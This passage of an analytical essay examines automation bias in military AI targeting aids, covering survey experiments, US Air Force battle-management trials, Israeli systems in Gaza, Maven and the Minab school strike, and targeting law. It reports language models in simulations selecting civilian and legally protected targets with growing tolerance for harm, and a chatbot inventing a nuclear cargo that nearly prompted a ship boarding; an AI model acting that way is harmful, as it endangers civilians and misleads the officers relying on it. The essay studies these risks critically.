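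Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. How readily they followed the AI depended on their background in AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured by knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated probability of a change was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. Participants also followed advice more often in the harder rounds and when they believed the adviser had been thoroughly tested.

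However, changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake. On average, participants had correctly identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, barely better than tossing a coin. Someone that bad at the task is sensible to follow a well-tested system, even when it turns out to be wrong. The curve therefore shows who follows AI advice, and only indirectly who trusts it too much.

### West Point cadets

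For the 2026 study, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They had invited all 529 students on a compulsory course and offered a tiny amount of course credit. The comparison group was 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. They measured errors only in the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

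| Measure | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds where the AI was wrong (estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch after correct AI advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Wrong advice from the AI misled the cadets less than half as often as it misled the public. The cadets were much better at recognising the aircraft to begin with, but the estimates in the third row adjust for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI.

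Information about whether the adviser had been tested also affected the cadets more than the comparable public. The cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when testing was described as still under way. For the public, the figures were 11.7% and 11.4%. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human analyst made little difference in either group. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to a colleague's opinion, which a second human reviewer would not necessarily correct.

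Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI made the cadets more careful, but they did not test this. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when many more people had used AI tools. They argue that this time gap does not matter because recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology. This is a good argument about identifying aircraft, but it is weaker when applied to how people react to AI advice. Cadets also differ from other students in ways unrelated to their lessons, since they applied to a military academy and were admitted.

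The last row of the table seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. The paper's total is 516 rounds, and 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, 44% of them with AI advice, make about 519. A cadet who recognised the aircraft, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues read the row as algorithm aversion and conclude that people in both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. They concede that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's own answer, and if it also includes agreement, it is almost no evidence of aversion.

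The study could not test errors of omission at all, because participants who received no advice had no chance to reconsider.

### Labels on a battlefield video

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, describes Australian experiments from 2024 that more closely resembled what a drone crew sees. Participants watched simulated battlefield scenes and decided whether to shoot. In some scenes, a commercial system called Athena AI detected, tracked and labelled the objects on the screen, while in others participants had only the picture.

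The labels made no significant difference, for better or worse, at least in fairly simple situations where people felt confident about what they saw. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that some fears about such software are premature and some hopes may be unfounded.

This is evidence against the idea that any label on a screen will override the viewer's judgement. It's also roughly what one would expect in a clear scene, where a correct label only repeats what the viewer already knows and a wrong one is easy to dismiss. A label can influence people more when the picture is ambiguous, as it was in the Kabul courtyard, but the experiments don't show whether it does.

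### From survey tasks to trained crews

Horowitz and Kahn defended the use of laypeople by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft with an aid, and that there was no reason to expect the public to do it differently. The West Point results are evidence against the second claim and suggest that a layperson's error rate is a poor estimate of a soldier's.

Surveys of laypeople are better at showing which factors make people rely on advice than how strongly those factors affect military operators. If thousands of people in nine countries are more willing to follow an adviser when a picture is harder to interpret, a tired sensor operator probably is too, though the size of the effect may differ.

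The cadets also differed from a real crew. They were students of about 22, and nobody would have died if they had picked the wrong aircraft. A real crew can ask another unit, compare a second sensor or wait, and may have to answer to a board for a mistake, all of which should make it check advice better. But a crew also works with the same system for months, and may become less careful if the advice is usually right. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. In the aircraft experiment, about half of the advice was wrong and each person received it at most ten times. Neither survey shows how carefully people check a recommendation after a long run of good ones.

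In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F-18 while operated by trained crews using their own equipment in a war. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in Patriot's automated tracking and its system for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones. In their account, an error in an automated aid started a cascade of human and machine failures, and the Army's habit of defaulting to automated settings made that cascade easier.

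That habit is hard to reproduce in a survey. Participants in the aircraft task gave their own identification first, which stood unless they changed it. With Patriot in automatic mode, the machine gave its identification first, which stood unless the crew intervened, so a crew could go along with a wrong identification without ever having formed its own opinion. The survey probably understates this danger because it makes everyone think before they hear the advice.

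It is less clear that the crews showed automation bias in the strict sense, meaning that they trusted the machine more than they had reason to. The Tornado met Patriot's criteria for a missile, so even an operator who distrusted the system might have had little evidence against its classification in the time available. Kahn and colleagues distinguish an operator's bias from an error by the senior officers who wrote the procedures. If those procedures tell personnel to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the error is the senior officers', and the operator need not be biased. On that view, teaching Patriot operators to be sceptical would have helped only if the Army had also given them a different default and a way to check the system's classifications.

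### The US Air Force's battle-management trials

Since 2025 the US Air Force has tested AI recommendations on a larger scale in its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software teams get about two weeks to build tools for battle managers, the officers who direct aircraft and match weapons to targets. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), the Air Force claimed that the tools in the first trial made planning seven times faster with no more mistakes than people made.

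The second trial, in the summer of 2025, dealt with choosing a weapon for an already identified target. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that human staff produced three courses of action in about sixteen minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, which works out to about 400 times faster per course of action.

Some of the plans would not have worked. In the example Claude gave to The War Zone, the software proposes a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy weather. Such a plan looks normal on the screen, and only someone who knows both the weapon and the forecast will notice the problem. Claude expected people to stay in the loop for the foreseeable future to catch these errors or fill small gaps in a plan.

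The Air Force's own release, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, was more positive. It reports that the software was about as accurate as people, and that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. In one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

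Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 for each problem. If 70% were valid, 1,800 would be unsound, and if 90% were valid, 600 would be. An officer who spent one minute on each of the 6,000 solutions would need 100 hours to check what one tool produced in an hour. Presumably the software would instead rank the solutions and the officer would look at only the top few, so the quality of the ranking would matter more than the overall share of valid solutions.

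The third trial, that autumn, had American, Canadian and British operators and a wider range of problems. Breaking Defense (2026) lists planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft whose home base was damaged, and protecting a disabled, drifting Navy vessel. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that the best tool produced plans in under a minute, and 97% of them were viable and tactically valid. People took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard.

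These figures are evidence against assuming that human planners are more reliable than the tools, but they compare the best of several tools with typical human performance. Breaking Defense reports only that at least one tool made fewer errors than the people did, so it is unclear how the others performed. The simulation also could not fully include weather, and staff added effects such as airfield closures by hand. The trial was therefore a weak test of whether the tools had learned to keep infrared weapons out of the clouds.

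The people mostly did finishing work and made the final choice. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, an operator who began as a sceptic, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on, and she came to trust the system more as the trial went on. That trust may have been well founded or the start of the complacency that Lyell and Coiera's review describes. Telling which would require knowing how many unsound plans the operators caught and how many they let through. The Air Force's accounts of the trials do not give these numbers.

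In May 2026 the Air Force linked several AI tools. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) describes one tool that identified and categorised objects, another that matched them with available forces, and a third that generated courses of action. Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said his team could now do five or six taskings in the 50 minutes to an hour that one used to take.

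Chaining tools makes the officer's check harder. If each of three tools is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right only about 86% of the time (0.95³). If the first tool mistakes a civilian lorry for a launcher, the other two may still work correctly and give the officer a well-made plan for attacking the lorry. The plan's quality may even make the identification seem more credible, unless the screen also shows the original image.

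The Air Force was still analysing the data when DefenseScoop reported on that trial. The service held another trial in the summer, with rules of engagement that changed during the scenario. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the tools freed up operators' attention, but gives no figures for speed or errors.

### Language models that choose targets

A plan can be viable and tactically valid but still illegal. For example, an aid might recommend attacking a power station that supplies a hospital. Two recent studies tested how often language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, choose such targets.

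Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, put three models, GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1, in charge of countries in a simulated crisis. Over 90 simulations set in three regions, the models chose actions turn by turn. The study scored their choices with four measures:

- Civilian Target Rate covers attacks on civilian objects, which the law forbids.
- Dual-use Target Rate covers attacks on objects with both civilian and military uses, such as some bridges or power stations.
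- Mean Simulated Non-combatant Casualty Value is the average civilian toll of the strikes a model selected, on the simulation's own scale.
- Max Simulated Non-combatant Casualty Value is the highest such toll.

All three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, with a mean casualty value of 28.4, while Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.90, with a mean casualty value of 17.6. Drinkall points out that an army choosing between models is therefore also choosing a level of legal risk. It may not realise this if it compares only speed and fluency.

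Tolerance for harm also grew during the simulations, with the mean casualty value rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. An officer who examined the first recommendations closely, found them restrained and then relaxed would be checking less carefully when the tolerance for harm was higher.

The study used commercial models that had not been adapted for military use, and no person reviewed their choices. The results show what an officer could see on screen, but Drinkall does not claim that they predict how a purpose-built system would behave.

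In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. They removed the names of countries and places and discarded scenarios that models appeared to have memorised. Specialists in military law annotated the scenarios, which include human shields, cultural sites and military targets next to protected buildings. A compliance score measures how often a model's recommendation stays within the law when a legal constraint applies. A separate score records whether the model mentions the constraint, which matters for a decision aid because an officer can act on a warning.

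The leading closed models mostly complied with the law, but small models designed to run on limited hardware broke it in nearly 70% of cases. Performance fell sharply when Li and colleagues compressed the models to save memory or withheld part of the intelligence. Asking a model to reason step by step before answering reduced violations considerably.

The gap between large and small models is a problem for armed drones. A headquarters with a good connection can use a large model, but a drone that has lost its link must run one small enough to fit on board. An army would therefore be most tempted to use small models, which are the most likely to break the law, where nobody can check them.

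The two studies use different scenarios and scores, so their percentages do not show whether models improved between them. Both predate the leading models of late 2026. Newer models may well do better, but an army would have to test the exact version it plans to use, including any compressed copy.

### The arithmetic of review

The number of wrong targets that reviewers approve depends on both the aid's accuracy and the reviewers' checking. If an aid nominates N targets, a share p of the nominations are correct, and reviewers catch a share c of the wrong ones, then the aid makes N(1 − p) errors and reviewers approve N(1 − p)(1 − c) of them.

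If an aid nominates 1,000 targets and 95% are correct (p = 0.95), 50 are errors. Reviewers who catch half of these errors (c = 0.5) approve the other 25. Ten reviewers working eight hours have 288,000 seconds between them, or 288 for each nomination. If the aid nominates 10,000 targets, they have about 29 seconds for each and will probably catch a smaller share of the errors.

| Nominations | Share correct | Share of errors caught | Seconds per case | Wrong approvals |
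|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | 50% | 288 | 25 |
| 10,000 | 95% | 50% | 29 | 250 |
| 10,000 | 95% | 10% | 29 | 450 |
| 1,000 | 98% | 10% | 288 | 18 |

In the third row, ten times as many nominations lead to eighteen times as many wrong approvals. Without review there would have been 500 wrong attacks, so the ten reviewers prevent only 50 in a full day's work. With such hurried checking, the aid would have to be right about 99.7% of the time to bring wrong approvals back down to 25.

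The last row shows what may happen when the aid improves and reviewers check less carefully. The aid's errors fall from 50 to 20, which would leave ten wrong approvals if people checked as well as before. If they now catch only one error in ten, 18 get through. This is still fewer than the earlier 25, so a more accurate aid can be worth having even if it makes people careless. But more than half of the expected improvement is lost, and an army that reported only the aid's accuracy would not notice the loss.

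Nobody has published a reliable value of c for a real targeting staff, but the West Point experiment allows a rough guess for its own task. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer about 8% of the time. They would also have agreed with it whenever they had made the same mistake, and they misidentified 23% of the aircraft in the practice rounds. This suggests that about 31% of the wrong advice would have gone uncorrected, which makes c roughly 0.7. The same calculation for comparable members of the public gives about 0.34. Both values are probably too high, because the practice rounds had no time limit. The cadets' low rate of automation bias therefore does not mean that they would have stopped nine out of ten wrong identifications.

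Reviewers can also reject correct nominations. If they reject 10% of the 950 correct ones in the first row, they lose 95 real targets while preventing 25 wrong attacks. A commander who sees only the lost targets will be tempted to tell reviewers to stop interfering, particularly if the unit rarely learns which of its approved targets were wrong.

The number of reviewers matters as much as the number of nominations, and armies want aids partly so that they can use fewer people. Kahn and colleagues write that, with the Maven Smart System, about twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than two thousand from the 2003 Iraq war. If an army cut the ten reviewers in the example to two, each would have 58 seconds per case for the original 1,000 nominations. Reviewers may take less care than the time allows, but press reports that officers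 in Gaza approved targets within seconds remain in dispute.

The share of correct nominations, p, can also change without warning. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) explain that AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ from their training data, and that operators cannot always see this happening. A model that learned to recognise flooded buildings from overhead pictures of Houston would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia. If p drops from 0.95 to 0.80 when a unit moves to a new front, 1,000 nominations contain 200 errors instead of 50, and reviewers who still catch half of them approve 100 wrong targets instead of 25. The reviewers would be checking at the same pace as before and would probably have no reason to suspect a change until somebody investigated the strikes.

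## Targeting aids in Gaza and Iran

Israel in Gaza and the United States in Iran have used targeting aids on a large scale. Neither military has published how long its officers looked at each recommendation or how many they rejected. Most of what outsiders know comes from anonymous officers, official statements and evidence from strike sites.

### Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy

+972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, described three Israeli systems in investigations published in November 2023 and April 2024. Gospel recommends buildings to attack. Lavender marks people as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Where's Daddy tracks people the army has already marked and alerts officers when one of them enters the family home.

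Gospel is the best documented of the three because the Israeli military described it on its website early in the war, calling it a tool that gives an analyst a recommendation. Before the war, Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the military, said that such a system had produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 fighting in Gaza, whereas analysts used to produce about 50 a year. These statements show that the system exists and is fast, but not how closely anyone examined the targets.

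The account of Lavender rests on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to +972 Magazine. They said that the system scored residents of Gaza on how likely they were to be militants, and that it marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war. The total depended on the score above which officers counted someone as a militant. Staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90% of them correct. The army then allowed officers to use the list without examining the intelligence behind each name. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

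If these figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong on the list by the army's own standard. At 20 seconds each, one officer could have approved the whole list in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour working days. Checking for a man's voice or name catches only women marked by mistake. The officers described errors that included police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, and people who shared a militant's name, and many of these would have been men. If one in ten of the wrongly marked people was a woman, the check would have removed 370 names and left 3,330. Not everyone on the list was attacked, so these figures are not estimates of deaths.

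The officers also described decisions made in advance for whole classes of target. Commanders reportedly accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a junior militant, and far more for a senior one. Attacking people at home was another such decision, and Where's Daddy made it easier to carry out. Time could pass between its alert and the bomb, and the officers said that strikes sometimes destroyed a house after the target had left. An approval given at the time of the alert was then out of date, like the order to a drone that has lost its link, but here somebody could have checked again.

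The Israeli military denies using AI to identify militants or to predict whether a person is one. It describes the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources rather than a list of people its forces may attack. It says its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law. It also denies any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

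The military and the officers contradict each other about what Lavender is. Their accounts of human checking may be compatible, since the military described what analysts must do and the officers described what happened, and people in a busy targeting room can ignore a strict directive. The officers' testimony is fairly strong evidence of practice in at least some rooms, because it is specific and several of them were describing their own part in it. But they all spoke to the same newsroom, and nobody outside the military has been able to compare their memories with the system's logs.

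Legal scholars have had to work from the same reports. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) examine the reported Israeli use and reject the view that such aids are harmless because they merely assist people. They argue that the systems increasingly take part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, which could constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. They attribute the danger to cognitive bias, system error and speed, and want regulators to look beyond autonomous weapons. Their general argument does not depend on the 20-second figure being exact, but whether an aid displaced human judgement about a particular target in Gaza depends on facts that the military disputes.

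### How Maven turns data into a target

The main American targeting aid is the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, use Maven as their model for explaining how military decision aids work. Applied to a strike, their account looks roughly like this:

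1. The system takes in images, sensor reports, intelligence reports, the positions of friendly forces and the weather. It links the reports that seem to concern the same thing and keeps the result up to date.
2. It produces information for each user's job. An officer in charge of artillery and missiles might see likely threats, their priority and the friendly units best placed to attack them.
3. Users arrange their own displays and workflows, and decide what to do.
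4. The system writes the target assignment in the right format and sends it to the unit that will fire. Because it connects directly to existing systems, nobody has to type the details in again.

A person can refuse a target at the third step. The workflow partly determines how good that opportunity is. Users can redesign the workflow to require one check to finish before the next begins, or to run several at once to save time.

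Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that staff plan a strike by clicking, dragging and dropping within one program, and finish in minutes what used to take hours or days. Maven can suggest targets and help rank the ways of hitting them, taking account of fuel and munitions. It also uses large language models such as Anthropic's Claude to scan and summarise documents.

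The Army's 18th Airborne Corps first tested Maven in August 2020, and the test went poorly. By 2022, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, Maven was a central part of the corps's targeting. It had 20,000 active users by 2025, and by early 2026 every American combatant command (a headquarters that runs operations in a region or field) had licences.

They repeat the claim that 20 people there in 2022 did the work of 2,000 in 2003, but this comparison counts staff rather than correct decisions. Communications and sensors also improved in the nineteen years between the two teams. If the output was the same, each person in the smaller team dealt with a hundred times as many targets as each person in the larger one. That could be harmless if the other 1,980 people mostly copied coordinates between systems. If some of them were there because they knew a district well enough to question a target,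 the smaller team lost a check that the ratio does not measure.

Public evidence on Maven's accuracy is old. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which human analysts correctly identified 84% of objects, while Maven identified about 60%, and less than 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The version used in Iran two years later may have been much better. These figures also measure only how well Maven recognises objects in images. A system that does this very well can still pass on a false record from a database.

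### The tempo of the war with Iran

The American air and missile campaign, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and to help choose weapons. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Just Security, an online law journal, calls this a tenfold increase over the number the military could process before Maven. By 11 March the total had reached 5,500, judging by the title of a video update that CSET cites. *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary for Foreign Policy In Focus, puts the number of American strikes at 13,500 and cites Reuters for the claim that Maven supported almost all of them.

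A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but that figure doesn't measure how long anyone had to consider a target, because many people work in parallel and staff had prepared many of the targets long before. Former officers told Albergotti that Central Command keeps a list of targets compiled over decades, which military lawyers review. For a target on that list, Maven's speed mattered mainly at the end, when staff chose what to hit on the first day and had to confirm that old information was still true. For a missile launcher that appeared that morning, staff had to make the entire decision within the faster process.

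Some questions about a target are hard to answer quickly. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, notes that British doctrine has a legal adviser say whether forces could lawfully attack and a policy adviser say whether they should. The policy adviser's answer may depend on an ally's reaction or on a village whose people supply intelligence. Summers thinks Western forces cannot keep their present form of oversight at machine speed, so they should redesign it and decide now which judgements must stay with people.

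Reports disagree about what the language models did. The Decoder writes that Claude, embedded in Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. A New York Times report, carried by the Oman Observer as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, states that Claude works with Maven but "does not directly create targets". Albergotti also describes a smaller role for Claude, summarising documents, and adds that language models were still far from able to make targeting decisions.

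The disagreement may come partly from treating Maven and Claude as one system. If Maven produced the list and Claude only summarised the files behind it, both "AI suggested the targets" and "Claude did not create targets" could be true. Summarising can still influence an approval, because an officer who reads a summary instead of a twenty-page file will not see that the latest photograph is ten years old unless the summary mentions it. No public record shows what officers in this war read before they approved a target. Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon over the company's limits on military use has not settled the matter either.

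On 11 March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and when to shoot, and that AI could turn work that took hours or even days into seconds. Nothing published contradicts his claim about human decisions. Staff picked targets in Maven, commanders ordered the strikes, and there are no reports of Maven firing anything by itself. But Cooper gave no figures for review times or refusals, so his statement is not enough to judge how closely staff and commanders examined the targets.

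### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) reports that two Tomahawk cruise missiles killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Iranian state media gave a higher count of 168 children and 14 adults, and Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) puts the total at about 180.

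The school stood beside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the force the United States meant to attack, and had once been part of that compound. By early 2016 the school had its own entrances, according to an analysis of satellite images in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. Torpey describes a 2018 image showing brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

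American databases still listed the site as military. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, and the people who prepared the strike never saw the note. Officers are supposed to use recent imagery to update old entries from the Defense Intelligence Agency. For years, the agency had paid more attention to Iran's missiles than to its navy, which was supposedly using the site.

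Military experts told Albergotti that reviewers would normally check such targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before an attack and send anything odd for a computer comparison of old and new images. It is unclear whether anyone requested a comparison for Minab, and a reviewer who saw only the old image would have had little reason to. The launch crew, last in the sequence, could hardly help, because crews that fire cruise missiles at fixed sites work from coordinates and, unlike MQ-9 crews, do not watch the target on video.

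The military had also lost most of the people whose job was to look for civilians. According to Torpey, officials told Bloomberg that the teams working to reduce civilian harm had shrunk by about 90% across the Defense Department, to fewer than 20 people. The team at Central Command had gone from ten people to one. No one on these teams looked at the Minab site before the missiles were launched.

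The US government has been slow to account for the strike. President Trump at first blamed Iran. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported that by 11 March a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault, and that the military had opened a formal investigation. Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April. In May Cooper said the inquiry was nearly over, but in July Egypt Independent's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026), a reprinted CNN story, reported that leaders had still not ordered a standard review of the intelligence. An official attributed the delay to the need to look further into failures that went back years.

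Members of Congress demanded the findings that month, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). By October, the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections, according to *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (Common Dreams, 2026).

A United Nations fact-finding mission published its own conclusions first, in September. Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports that the mission found American forces had acted recklessly before hitting the school and a sports centre in another town, Lamerd. According to Torpey, the mission saw reasonable grounds to believe that the attack on the school was a war crime, because the United States had failed in its duty to verify the target and knew of a substantial risk that it was civilian. The Defense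 Department declined to comment on the report.

### Whether AI caused the error

No public source shows that AI mistook the school for a military building. The database entry was out of date by 2017, three years before the 18th Airborne Corps first experimented with Maven, and people failed to correct it. Militaries made similar mistakes long before they had such software. For example, NATO mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

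In March, Albergotti's sources concluded that people, not AI, were to blame. They argued that software would probably have avoided the error, since comparing satellite images or searching the internet could have revealed the school. But in September, officials who described the unreleased Pentagon review to Bloomberg said that staff had entered the site into Maven along with other candidates, and that Maven returned it as a recommended target for the first day. They also said that some people at Central Command had relied on Maven too much, and that some users expected it to flag outdated records or contradictions in the intelligence, although it is not clear why.

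Maven could therefore have contributed in several ways, with very different amounts of evidence for each:

| Possible contribution | What officials or reporters describe | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| It misidentified the building in an image | Nothing of the kind | The full report is unpublished |
| It recommended a site with a false record | Maven recommended it for the first day | Why it did so, and whether staff would have chosen the site anyway |
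| Users thought it had checked the record | Some users expected it to flag old data | Whether those who approved this target were among them |
| It left less time for checking | Work on target lists shrank from hours to minutes | How much of the haste came from leaders who wanted an overwhelming opening attack |

The third possibility would be automation bias in the form of an omission, and it bears most on human judgement. An analyst who knew that Maven did not check the age of its data might have opened a recent picture, while one who believed that it did could have taken the absence of a warning as a reason not to. Both analysts would have pressed the same button, and Maven would have worked as designed.

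Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence of a fault in its software. That may be correct under its contract. But after the strike, the company added functions that recheck the intelligence and flag inconsistencies, and these have reportedly already caught some anomalies. So the kind of warning users had expected was technically possible. It still might not have saved the school, because a function that searches only the main database would have missed the analyst's note, as people did.

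Just Security, however, mentions recent reporting that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike. If this is true, somebody raised the problem, and the failure at that point was a human decision to go ahead. Others below them may still have relied on Maven. The New York Times reported in March that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were at fault, so the unpublished report may well contain an answer.

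Torpey describes another incident, in which the AI itself produced the false information. A special operations analyst consulted a chatbot, which invented a cargo of nuclear weapon components on a Chinese-flagged ship supposedly bound for Iran, and American forces nearly boarded the ship. At Minab, the false information was already in the records. Better software would help with errors like the invented cargo, but when a record is out of date, someone has to correct the database, or at least distrust it.

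### What secret approvals leave unknown

In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified that the target was accurate, according to Common Dreams. The Pentagon had still not answered publicly in September, citing the continuing investigation.

On 16 September the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives, held a hearing in Washington on military AI. The notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, a university ethics centre and an institute for governance. Oliverio (2026) reported that evening, in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, that witnesses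 had warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. The warning was reasonable, but nobody on the list represented the Pentagon or Palantir, the two organisations that could have said how approval worked in Iran. Bloomberg's account of the internal review appeared two days later.

Without the records, outsiders can learn little from the outcome of a strike about the people who approved it. Suppose the school in Minab was the only wrong target among the first 1,000, which nobody outside the military can know. The list might have contained only that error, which the reviewers missed because they checked nothing. Or it might have contained 100 errors, of which careful reviewers caught 99. Outsiders would see one school hit in either case, so they could not tell an accurate list with no working human check from a poor list with an excellent check.

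The number of targets that people rejected would help to distinguish the two armies. It might be zero in the first and would be at least 99 in the second. Some rejections could be mistaken, so investigators would also need to know the reasons for them. Neither the United States nor Israel has published this number for these wars. An enemy would learn little from the total about intelligence sources or which sites remained on the list, so there seems to be little reason to keep it secret.

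Secrecy also distorts which cases become known. When an officer reviewing a recommendation finds a playground and removes the site from the list, there is no strike for journalists to investigate. The public record could therefore make reviewers seem worse than they are. It may also omit many of their failures, particularly when a mistaken strike left no survivors to report it, or when the dead were adult men whom an army could describe as fighters. Minab became known within days because so many of the victims were children and anyone could look up the school.

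Even without a log, an outsider can tell that the approval of that one target did not include a successful check of a fact available on Google Maps, no matter who gave it or how long it took. The Gaza testimony describes how officers say they worked across many targets, but an outsider cannot match a particular 20-second approval to a particular house. Investigators with access to both militaries' systems could combine the two kinds of evidence by taking a strike that went wrong and finding out what the approving officer had on the screen, for how long, and whether anyone had tried to stop the strike.

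## What the laws of war ask of the person who authorises an attack

The standard for judging an officer's decision to approve a strike comes mainly from Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. It requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians and civilian property (distinction), to refrain from attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm (proportionality), and to take care to reduce civilian harm (precautions).

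The United States, Israel and Iran are not parties to the protocol, but these duties bind them as customary law, which arises when states consistently follow a practice because they consider it legally required. The ICRC describes customary rules that parallel the protocol and cover civil wars as well as wars between states. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation, cites Rule 15 of the ICRC's study of customary law for the duty to take precautions. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, also accepts that precautions in attack bind every state, although he is one of the main critics of the idea that the law requires human judgement.

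### Distinction

Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 51 protects civilians from attack except while they take a direct part in the fighting. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or disabling it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

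An aid can help more with judging whether a target contributes to military action than with judging whether destroying it would bring a military advantage. If the aid counts forty army lorries crossing a bridge each night, that is good evidence that the bridge contributes to military action. The advantage of destroying the bridge depends on the attacker's plans and on what else the enemy can use. If the enemy has just opened another crossing nearby, destroying the bridge may achieve almost nothing, even if the count is accurate.

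Software may also establish that a civilian is driving a lorry full of shells, but somebody has to decide whether the driving is close enough to the fighting to count as taking a direct part in it. Driving shells to a gun that is firing generally counts, while driving them from a factory to a distant port generally doesn't.

When in doubt, the protocol requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian, and that a place normally in civilian use, such as a school, is not serving the enemy's forces. A confidence score of 85% from an aid leaves some doubt, but the protocol gives no percentage at which doubt stops mattering. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reject a single threshold because they think it does not reflect how armed forces choose targets. It seems odd to demand the same certainty about a launcher that is about to fire on a city as about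 a parked lorry that will still be there tomorrow. If the required certainty varies with the situation, an engineer does not settle the legal question by setting one confidence threshold for every target.

### Proportionality

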